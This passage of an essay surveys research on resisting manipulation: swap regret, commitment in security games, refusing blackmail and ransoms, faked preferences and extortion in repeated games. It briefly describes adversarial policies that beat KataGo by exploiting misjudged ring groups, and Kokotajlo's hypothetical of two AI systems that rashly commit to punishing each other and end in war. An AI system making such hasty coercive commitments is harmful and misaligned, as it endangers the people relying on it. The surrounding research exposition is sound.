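Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely picks an action whose past total is well behind another's. Hedge is one such learner. With a smaller reward for Left, the manipulator's average gets close to 1 a round. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect to the "force of memory" in these algorithms. The manipulator spent the first half of the game making Middle look bad, and the learner didn't have enough evidence to the contrary until the game was over.

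### Regret about swaps

In every round in which the learner played Right, the manipulator played Bottom, so the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in those rounds. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this mistake because it compares the learner only with a single action used in every round, and Middle did badly in the first half.

*Swap regret* also counts mistakes of this kind. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of that action with some other one. For a *no-swap-regret* learner, the average gain from all such replacements shrinks towards zero. In 2005, Blum and Mansour published a way to build such a learner by running a separate copy of a no-regret method for each action and assigning each copy the rounds in which the learner uses that action.

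Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-swap-regret learner, no manipulator can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, even if it knows the learning rule and plans the whole contest in advance. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's move. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the manipulator's moves amount to some mixture of Top and Bottom. If Left or Middle were a clearly better reply to that mixture, the learner would have large swap regret, which the method rules out. So Right must be roughly a best response to the mixture. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the manipulator can get from any mixture that the learner answers with a best response, so the manipulator averages no more than that value over these rounds. The same argument applies to each of the other two groups, the rounds with Left and the rounds with Middle.

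Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, and in games where the learner has only two actions. The checker's game meets both conditions, so the checker is protected. With two actions, the gain from swapping them in every round equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. If neither of those gains anything, swapping doesn't either.

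By this theorem, the third premise does not hold for learners of this type. However long the manipulator studies the method, in the long run it can do no better than choose one strategy and keep to it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) also shows that all no-swap-regret methods allow the same long-run outcomes, so a manipulator has no reason to care which one it faces.

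The paper finds that any method that does clearly better than a no-swap-regret method against some opponents does worse against at least one other. Hedge lacks this guarantee in some games. But resisting manipulation isn't always best for the learner. In some contract problems the paper cites, both sides earn more when the learner uses a method that the other side can steer.

The guarantee limits the manipulator's gains but doesn't directly protect the learner's own payoff, so a learner that can't be tricked may still do badly against a strong leader. The limit still allows the manipulator its full Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the game, a manipulator who knows the payoffs can get almost that much from any no-regret learner by repeating a single mixed strategy.

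### Private information

A learner can also give away information by learning. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, studies an advertiser that bids on a platform and privately knows how much it values each advertisement. The platform knows the advertiser's learning algorithm and sees its bids.

Suppose an advertisement is worth either £2 or £8 to an advertiser, and the platform charges £5 in each of the first 500 of 10,000 auctions. A higher-value advertiser soon learns to bid, and a lower-value one soon learns not to. The platform then knows which one it is dealing with, and for the remaining 9,500 auctions it charges £7.99 if the value is £8 or £1.99 if it is £2. If the higher-value advertiser bids every time, it makes £1,500 in the first phase and only £95 in the rest. At a constant price of £5, it would have made £30,000.

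This advertiser has no regret of either kind, because bidding was its best action in every auction. Okumura proves that every no-regret algorithm lets the platform extract almost all of the advertiser's gains in the long run. That includes every no-swap-regret algorithm, since these are also no-regret algorithms. Deng and colleagues' theorem still holds here, but it only limits the manipulator to what it could get by leading with full knowledge of the learner's payoffs. A platform that knows the advertisement is worth £8 can charge £7.99, so the learner loses by letting the platform find out that value.

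Okumura's solution is to make learning conditional on the platform's behaviour. For a short initial period, the algorithm behaves the same way whatever the advertisement is worth. It then learns as usual, but tests whether the platform's terms still look like draws from a fixed distribution. If they have changed in a way that suggests the platform is adapting, the algorithm permanently stops bidding. A platform that wants to keep the advertiser's business must therefore act as if it had fixed its policy in advance. In the long run, the advertiser does at least as well as it would under the single set of terms that maximises the platform's revenue when the platform doesn't know what the advertisement is worth.

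A manipulator who knows less about the learner's algorithm than the platform knew about the advertiser's may not be able to find out the learner's payoffs at all. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) describes two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any plan the manipulator adopts, some no-regret learner will keep the manipulator well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. The manipulator can't tell the games apart quickly enough, because the learner can hide the difference while incurring only a little regret. If the manipulator knows more about how the learner updates, it can sometimes work out the payoffs in a small share of the rounds and then steer the learner as before. The paper proves this for two families of learning rules.

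### Sequences of moves and groups of learners

Swap regret is easy to define when the learner picks one action from a list, but harder when the learner has private information or makes several moves in a row. Suppose a guard watches each of two gates on half of all nights. The guard could watch both gates on half the nights and neither on the rest, or watch one gate each night. If the payoffs depend only on how often each gate has a guard, the two schedules are equivalent. But the swap "whenever you would watch both gates, watch neither" changes the first schedule and not the second.

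Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, get round this by considering every way of splitting the record of play into pairs of strategies, one for each side, and using the split that gives the learner the least regret. They call this minimum *profile swap regret*, and prove that a method is safe from manipulation exactly when it becomes negligible per round. Calculating it from a record of play is computationally hard, but they find an efficient algorithm that keeps it low. The manipulator's total gain above its Stackelberg value then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, which largely removes this limit on the earlier theorem for two-player games.

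Groups of learners are harder to protect from manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner can adapt to all of them. They show that the owner may be able to manipulate the group even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret method. A single learner can randomise over its whole plan, but sellers who share no private source of randomness must randomise separately, so they can't coordinate their choices within a round.

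The effect doesn't always favour the manipulator. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game in which a player facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value, which can't happen against a single learner.

Collina and colleagues do construct methods that protect the sellers jointly, but every seller must follow the scheme and find an equilibrium of a new game in each round. Nobody knows a fast way to find these equilibria in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that any scheme giving the same protection and low regret would provide one, so the difficulty probably can't be avoided in general.

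### How hard it is to find the best manipulation

Planning a manipulation can also take a lot of computation. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the running totals for its actions, so the manipulator has to find the most profitable path through the possible totals. In the three-action game, one switch from Top to Bottom was enough. But *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in general no fast algorithm can find a plan that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, including Hedge, even if the manipulator knows the learning rule exactly.

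Their proof uses games in which planning the manipulation amounts to solving a hard puzzle about networks. The manipulator first has to make certain actions attractive to the learner and then profit from them, and some combinations of actions interfere with each other. These games show that no planning method works well in every game. In an ordinary game, though, a learner may still lose a lot to a simple plan, because the manipulator can profit without finding the best one.

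In zero-sum games, the manipulator can easily find a nearly optimal plan by playing its best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. This is easy mainly because the learner's regret limits the manipulator to a small gain.

A learner that resists manipulation may be easier to lead. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) studies opponents who must discover their best leading strategy by watching how the learner responds. In one family of games, this takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the game against mean-based learners. The long memory that lets a manipulator mislead a mean-based learner also makes that learner's preferences slow to discover.

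### Attacks on Go programs

The board game Go is finite and zero-sum, and neither player has hidden information. There is therefore a perfect strategy that needs no randomness and would still work if the opponent knew it. Nobody can compute this strategy, so Go programs rely on neural networks that evaluate common positions very well but may evaluate unusual ones poorly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. It won by leading KataGo to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring, rather than by being a strong player in the ordinary sense. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

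Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences. They used a version of KataGo trained on positions of the kind that had defeated it, put another program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a third on a different type of network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

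Up to 2024, then, the third premise had held for Go in every round these researchers played. Each attacker trained against a program that had stopped learning, an advantage that a forger doesn't have against Hedge. The defenders were also spending resources to remove one weakness at a time from a method that nobody can check in full, whereas the checker's mix had no weakness for the forger to find.

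## Does a public commitment by the reasoner deter manipulation?

A reasoner can announce a method in advance and bind itself to follow it, instead of adapting to each new manipulation. The shop with the refund desk did this by signing a contract to have 70 per cent of the kettles opened, and the fraudsters stayed away. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when two sides compete but also share some interests, one of them can gain by giving up options, because the other then has to adjust.

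In one illustration, two people parachute into different parts of a mountain range, each with a map and a radio, and want to meet. If one radio can send but not receive, its owner can announce a position and wait there, and the other person has to do all the walking. The owner would therefore gain by breaking the receiver on purpose, as long as the other person believed it was broken.

### What a commitment is worth

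Suppose shopkeepers may under-report their sales to a tax office. Each one who cheats costs the office 2. An audit costs the office 1 and recovers nothing, but a shopkeeper caught cheating is fined. Cheating therefore gains a shopkeeper 1 without an audit and loses him 1 with one.

Whatever the shopkeepers do, the office saves 1 on each shopkeeper it doesn't audit. Without a commitment it therefore never audits, every shopkeeper cheats, and it loses 2 on each. If it commits to auditing everyone, they are all honest and it loses only 1 on each. It does better still by committing to audit slightly more than half of them, chosen at random. Cheating gains nothing on average when exactly half are audited, so above half the shopkeepers do strictly better by being honest, and the office loses just over 0.5 on each.

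*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves the general result that, in a two-player game, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. This holds even if a mediator helps the players coordinate by privately recommending an action to each.

The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in equilibrium, so it loses nothing by going first. If the other side is indifferent between several replies, the leader can usually shift its probabilities slightly so that the reply it wants becomes the other side's best one. Committing can also gain the leader nothing, as with the checker, which does no better by publishing its mix than by keeping the same mix private.

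The result holds only if the follower observes the leader's probabilities, but not the action drawn from them, and replies in its own best interest. To find the best commitment, the leader also needs to know what the follower wants. The result is also limited to two players. With three or more, von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail.

### When it doesn't matter who is watching

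Audits deter only shopkeepers who know about them, so a tax office that audits half the shops in secret pays for the audits without deterring cheating. Similarly, a reasoner who can't tell whether the manipulator is observing its strategy may not know whether to use its best commitment or its equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show that in many contests over protecting targets, the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy.

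In a *security game*, a defender divides limited resources among several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. Protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but their interests need not be exactly opposed. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. One guard can protect target A or target B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If the attack fails, both sides get 0.

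If the attacker can watch, the guard should spend three-quarters of the time at A and one-quarter at B, which makes attacking either target worth 0.75 to the attacker. Guarding A very slightly less then makes A the attacker's better choice, and because the guard is usually there, the defender loses only about 0.25. If the attacker can't watch, the guard's equilibrium schedule is the same, but the attacker picks each target half the time and the defender loses 0.5. The defender would therefore prefer to be watched, but can choose the schedule without knowing whether the attacker can watch.

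Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy if the attacker hits a single target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. If there are several equilibria, the defender can't pick the wrong one, because each of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with each of the attacker's.

Los Angeles International Airport meets the condition. Police there used a program based on these games to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. Air marshals don't meet it, because they have to fly complete tours and can't cover only the outward flight. To see how much this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and this share dropped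 to zero as the number of possible tours grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often.

In one of their examples, with names added, a defender has one guard to protect an embassy and two warehouses, and an attacker hits two of these sites at once. The defender loses 11 if the embassy is attacked, or 10 if the guard is there, and loses 3 for each warehouse attacked, or nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gains 3 from attacking the embassy if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and gains 2 from attacking an unguarded warehouse and nothing from a guarded one.

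If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two-thirds of the time at the embassy, which is just enough to make the attacker choose the warehouses. The defender then loses 5. If the attacker isn't watching, the guard's presence can't deter him, and the guard saves only 1 at the embassy but 3 at a warehouse. In equilibrium, the guard therefore never goes to the embassy, the attacker always does, and the defender loses 12.5.

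Using the first schedule against an attacker who is not watching raises the defender's loss only from 12.5 to about 12.8, while using the second against one who is watching raises it from 5 to 12.5. In this case, unless the attacker is almost certainly not watching, the defender should act as if he is.

### Refusing threats

Audits and patrols stop someone from taking something. A threat is different, because the manipulator needs the target's cooperation to earn anything. Suppose that a threat costs the manipulator 1 to make, brings in 10 if the target pays, and costs 2 to carry out if the target refuses. If the target refuses with probability r, the manipulator's average gain is

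10(1 − r) − 2r − 1 = 9 − 12r.

This is zero when r is 75 per cent. A target known to refuse more often than that isn't worth threatening.

This figure assumes that the manipulator carries out the threat after a refusal. If he never does, he saves the 2 it would have cost him, and the target must refuse more than 90 per cent of the time to deter him. (A manipulator who has bound himself in advance to carry it out raises other difficulties.) If making the threat and carrying it out cost only 0.1 each, the target must refuse more than 98 per cent of the time. Always refusing deters all of these manipulators, and it is easier to verify. A single payment disproves a claim never to pay, but an outsider would have to see many cases to tell a refusal rate of 80 per cent from one of 60.

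The policy has a drawback when someone makes a threat anyway, whether because they want revenge or publicity, haven't heard of the policy, or don't believe it. Suppose the target would lose 10 by paying and 30 if the threat were carried out.

| Target's policy | Average loss to a manipulator who responds to incentives | Average loss to one who threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 |
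| Refuse 80% of the time | 0 | 26 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 30 |

If a share s of potential manipulators threaten whatever the target's policy, a target who always refuses loses 30s on average, and one who always gives in loses 10. Refusing is better if s is less than one-third or, more generally, less than the loss from giving in divided by the loss from a carried-out threat. A target who would lose much more from a carried-out threat than from giving in should therefore refuse only if nearly all potential manipulators respond to incentives.

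### Unfair splits

A similar calculation applies to bargaining. Suppose a proposer and a reasoner can share 10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. If the reasoner accepts anything above zero, a proposer who knows this will claim nearly everything. If the reasoner commits to rejecting any offer below 5, a selfish proposer will offer 5. But a proposer who sincerely believes he deserves 6 may refuse to offer 5, and then both get nothing.

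Yudkowsky suggested a softer rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 post on LessWrong. The reasoner accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that a fair offer would have earned the proposer more. If the proposer claims 6, the reasoner accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, the payoff from a fair offer.

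| Proposer's claim | Reasoner accepts just under | Proposer's average, just under | Reasoner's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accepts | 5 (exactly) | 5 (exactly) |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The acceptance rate should fall slightly faster than the table shows as the claim rises, so that the proposer has no reason to claim more. For example, if the reasoner accepts a claim of 6 with a probability of 82 per cent, the proposer gets an average of 4.92 and the reasoner gets 3.28.

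If the proposer thinks that 6 is fair and won't change the offer, the reasoner loses about 0.67 on average by following the rule instead of accepting 4 every time. The proposer loses 1. A reasoner who rejects anything below 5 would lose the whole 4. The reasoner loses the same amount under the rule when the proposer isn't considering fairness, such as a shop with fixed prices, and the rule deters nothing in that case.

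Two people who both follow the rule but disagree about fairness can waste less. Suppose one thinks 5 each is fair, while the other thinks he should get 6 and his partner 4. If he claims 5.56 and his partner accepts nine times in ten, he averages 5 and his partner averages 4. Neither gets more than the other considers fair, so neither can profit by inventing a convenient idea of fairness. Together they lose an average of 1 instead of 1.67.

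Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always betray. A reasoner who thinks 12 each is fair may meet someone who would rather have 13 and leave the reasoner 11. They could settle on 11 for the other player and 10 for the reasoner, since each then does worse than if they had accepted the other's division. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

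The rule is simple when the two sides are dividing money, because both can see what the proposer would gain. If only the proposer knows how much he values what they are dividing, he can understate that value to make his share look smaller.

### Refusing without a prior promise

A shop can bind itself by signing a contract with an inspector, but a person who receives a blackmail letter has usually made no such commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a rational agent doesn't need one. In their theory, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. Anyone who predicts the agent well is computing the same function, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, it should imagine a different prediction too.

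They illustrate this with a blackmailer who holds information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

Causal and evidential reasoners both pay when the letter arrives, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer targets them because they would pay. Either would buy a device that forced it to refuse, if it could do so beforehand. A functional reasoner compares the policies of paying and refusing. If its policy is to pay, it gets the letter and loses $1,000, but if its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts this and never starts the program, so no letter comes. It therefore chooses the policy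 of refusing, and would refuse even if it received the letter.

Suppose the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. The functional reasoner refuses if this happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time and pays if it happens more often. An error rate of 0.09 per cent makes refusing cost $900 on average, less than the $1,000 price of giving in, while a rate of 0.11 per cent makes it cost $1,100. The threshold is the price of giving in divided by the harm from refusing, as it was for a target who had bound itself in advance. Mistaken predictions have the same effect here as manipulators who threaten regardless had in that case.

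A public commitment deters a blackmailer only if the blackmailer can tell what the victim will do. Anyone can claim to follow functional decision theory, and someone who would in fact pay gains just as much from the claim as someone who wouldn't. A blackmailer who has only the victim's word therefore has no reason to believe it.

There is also a dispute about whether refusing blackmail is a rational choice or just the result of a useful commitment. Both sides agree that you should commit to refusing beforehand if you can. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a LessWrong post, proposes the second view. It suggests making one general commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who does this acts as functional decision theory recommends, but needn't believe that each act is rational at the time.

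The post tests this on an extreme case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if he predicted you would take the right one. Otherwise, the left box is empty. You see a bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory says to take it and burn to death, because agents who would do so almost always find the box empty and avoid the cleaning. Many people think this refutes the theory. On the commitment view, taking the left box is a terrible choice that someone might still make out of loyalty to an earlier plan.

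The post's author doesn't ultimately accept the commitment view, doubting that anyone can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside. In the comments, the decision theorist Wei Dai objects that the view gives up too soon on the idea that we should simply do what is rational at all times.

The dispute mostly doesn't matter for deterrence, since a blackmailer cares about what the victim will do, not what to call it. The two views can recommend different actions if the blackmailer made her prediction before the victim made any commitment. A causal reasoner then has no reason to bind itself against her, because nothing it does can change her prediction. A functional reasoner still refuses her. The post argues that this difference is unimportant for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail to notice it.

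### Ransoms

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms rely on the same calculation, often with a hostage's life at stake. Reinhard Selten's 1977 model of kidnapping includes a kidnapper who may kill the hostage in anger, and who is more likely to do so the further the family's offer falls short of his demand. His threat is dangerous even if he doesn't plan to carry it out. The family also has little reason to refuse in order to deter future kidnappings, since most of the benefit would go to other families.

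A government can take those other families into account, but its pledge may not hold. Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler argued in 1988 that a promise never to negotiate deters hostage-taking only if potential kidnappers fully believe it and want nothing except concessions from the government. If a hostage is important enough, the government will be tempted to make an exception, and kidnappers who expect this have a reason to look for important hostages.

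The most direct statistical evidence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a model to identify when the rate of kidnappings shifted. Successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

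These large effects fit the idea that kidnappers respond to what they expect to earn. But concessions aren't random. A period in which terrorist groups are growing stronger might produce both more concessions and more kidnappings, and a statistical model can't fully rule that out. Other researchers have found little convincing evidence that the American no-concessions policy deters kidnappers.

Refusing also doesn't stop kidnappings altogether. Despite its policy of not paying, the United States had 84 victims from 2001 until about the time of the study, more than any other country. Sandler thinks that the number would have been much higher if it had paid, and that the remaining kidnappers wanted publicity. They are like the manipulators in the threat example who threaten regardless. The risk of being killed doesn't seem to deter them either. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties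 generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups in the period.

### Commitments that are hard to see

Kyle Bagwell pointed out in 1995 that the advantage of commitment can disappear if there is even a small chance that the other side misperceives it. Suppose that at the start of each year, the tax office decides whether to audit every shopkeeper or none. The shopkeepers then hear a rumour about the decision, and the rumour is right 95 per cent of the time.

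If neither side randomises, the only stable outcome is the one without commitment, in which the office never audits and everyone cheats. Shopkeepers who were certain of an audit would put any rumour of no audits down to the 5 per cent of rumours that are wrong, and stay honest. The office could then skip the audits and save 1 on each shopkeeper without losing anything, so the shopkeepers would be wrong to be certain. The same argument works if rumours are right 99.9 per cent of the time.

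In 1997, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Suppose that the office audits with a probability of 95 per cent and the rumour is right 95 per cent of the time. Shopkeepers who hear that there will be an audit are honest. For those who hear that there won't be one, an audit and no audit are equally likely, because an audit followed by a wrong rumour has the same probability, 0.95 × 0.05, as no audit followed by a right one. These shopkeepers do equally well by cheating or being honest, and if they cheat about 56 per cent of the time, the office does equally well by auditing or not. Its average loss is about 1.06, close to the 1 it would lose if everyone could see its decision. With a rumour that is right 99 per cent of the time, the loss is about 1.01.

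A little noise therefore needn't destroy the advantage. But the outcome where the office never audits and everyone cheats is also stable, and the office can't be sure of avoiding it. An enforceable contract that outsiders can inspect avoids this problem, because the office can no longer quietly skip the audits.

Some commitments are less vulnerable because the reasoner has no reason to abandon them secretly. In the security games that meet Korzhyk and colleagues' condition, the guard's best public schedule is also an equilibrium strategy, so it doesn't rely on anyone seeing it. Refusing all threats is similar if the policy deters every threat, because a target who is never threatened gains nothing from being secretly willing to pay. But if some threats come regardless, a secret payer saves 20 on each one, while the manipulators who respond to incentives still believe the public refusal. For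 example, a government that denounces ransoms but pays them through intermediaries deters kidnappers until they find out about the payments.

### Opponents who fake their preferences

To choose the best commitment, the reasoner has to know what the manipulator wants. It could try to learn this by committing to one strategy after another and watching the replies. Gan and colleagues show that the manipulator can exploit this by replying as if he wanted something else.

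In the example with the guard, the attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. Suppose he behaves as though both were worth 1. The defender then splits the guard's time equally between the two targets. The attacker attacks A, which is consistent with his pretence, and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 on average, compared with 0.75 without the pretence. The defender's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5. As long as the attacker keeps up this pretence, the defender can't distinguish him from someone who really values both targets equally.

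The half-and-half schedule is also the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that, in their security games, an attacker who can pretend to have any preferences can always do as well as possible by making the defender learn a maximin strategy. If that strategy leaves every target partly but not fully protected, every optimal pretence leads the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender then does no better or worse than a cautious defender who never tried to learn.

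The follower can manipulate the leader without knowing the leader's payoffs at the start. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) consider a follower who can present many false sets of preferences and see how the leader responds to each. They prove that the follower can find the best pretence in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such repeated attempts are realistic on an online platform, where one person can open many accounts and pass as different customers.

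Their proof builds on an earlier result by Birmpas and colleagues. In any two-player game, a follower who fakes preferences can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower chooses the response that is worst for the leader unless the leader plays the strategy the follower wants. In the worst case, the leader loses the whole advantage of going first.

Gan and colleagues respond by having the defender announce a policy that specifies in advance what to do for each set of preferences the attacker might display, instead of always using the strategy that looks best against those preferences. Suppose that when the attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender guards A half the time but B only 49 per cent of the time. An attacker who pretends to value them equally then has to attack B to keep up the pretence. This gains him about 0.5, less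 than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

That single change isn't enough, since he could pretend to value A at 1.1 instead. The defender would then guard A about 52 per cent of the time, and he could gain about 1.43 on average by attacking it. A useful policy has to deal with every pretence at once. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method of finding the best policy, by their measure, for security games in which the defender can list the possible types of attacker. They also suggest a rougher method for when the defender can't. In randomly generated games, both did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation. But Chen and colleagues note that in general two-player games, finding the best policy, or even one close to it, is computationally hard.

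A patient leader can also deter pretending, because it leaves the follower worse off at first, when he gives up his real best response, and benefits him only later. Chen and colleagues cite work by Haghtalab and colleagues on leaders who value the future as much as the present and followers who don't. In that case, the leader can learn in a way that makes honest replies the follower's best choice. A follower who is more patient than the leader has the advantage instead, since he can take as long as he needs to find the best pretence and then benefit from it for the rest of the contest.

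## What if the manipulator can commit as well?

A target's reputation for refusing threats deters a blackmailer who is still deciding whether to threaten, but not one who has already committed to carrying out the threat. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how, when both sides can commit, each gains by doing so before it learns what the other will do. They therefore compete to commit first instead of competing on tactics.

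In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels, they crash.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents who consider only the consequences of their options, not how they came to have them. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. Between such agents, "first" refers to the order in which they learn about each other, not the time on the clock. A driver who never looks up can't be influenced by a wheel lying in the road, even if it has been there for an hour.

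### Dividing ten

Suppose two parties have 10 to divide. Each can either commit to taking 8 or wait. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Other party waits | Other party commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 8 | 0 |
| Wait | 5 | 2 |

Each party does best to wait and accept 2 if the other is going to commit, and to commit if the other is going to wait. There are therefore two equilibria in which one party commits and the other waits, but each party prefers a different one.

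If nothing distinguishes the parties, they may end up in the symmetric equilibrium, where each commits with the same probability p. Committing then earns 8(1 − p) on average and waiting earns 2p + 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 3/5. In 36 per cent of cases both parties commit and get nothing. Each averages 3.2, less than the 5 each would get if both waited.

Both parties do worse the more a lone committer can take. If a lone committer takes d, the same calculation gives p = (d − 5)/5 and an average payoff of d(10 − d)/5.

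| Lone committer takes | Each commits | Both commit | Each party's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

If each party can see whether the other has committed, the earlier one gets 8, so each has a reason to commit a little earlier than the other. This resembles an arms race, except that the parties give up thinking time instead of money. The race has a limit, because neither can commit before starting to think. At that limit, neither knows what the other has done, so they are back to the game in the first table.

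Agents that hurry to commit may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different standard formulas for a fair division, so a request that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Both would have gained from thinking for longer, but each would have risked the other committing first. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

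### Extortion in a repeated game

A committed manipulator does best against an opponent who keeps adapting. The clearest example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

For decades, researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. An *extortionate* strategy enforces the relation

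extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (opponent's average − 1),

whatever the opponent does. The number χ is the *extortion factor*. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the opponent over the 1 that each would get from constant betrayal.

One strategy with a factor of 3 uses only the result of the previous round. The extortioner cooperates with probability 9/13 if both players cooperated, and with probability 7/13 if it betrayed an opponent who cooperated. If the opponent betrayed, the extortioner always betrays. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It therefore averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, while the opponent averages 7 × 3/11, or about 1.91.

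| Opponent cooperates | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| In half of rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | 1 | 1 |

Both the opponent and the extortioner score highest on average when the opponent always cooperates. An opponent that keeps adjusting to raise its own score therefore moves towards the behaviour that suits the extortioner best, while the extortioner never has to adjust. Dyson sums up the winning strategy as "go to lunch" in the introduction to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012).

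Two extortioners get 1 each when they play each other, since neither will be the first to cooperate. Like the two committers dividing 10, each relies on the other giving way. This makes extortion hard to sustain in a population where everyone plays everyone else. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate strategies are not stable in such a population and evolve into less coercive ones. Zero-determinant strategies are the wider family that enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores. Extortioners don't have to play each other when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does better in that case.

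### People against extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was or how long the game would last. The payoffs were as above, at 10 cents a point. Thirty faced an extortionate program, in some cases the one with a factor of 3. The other 30 faced a *generous* program, which also rewards cooperation but never earns more than its opponent in the long run.

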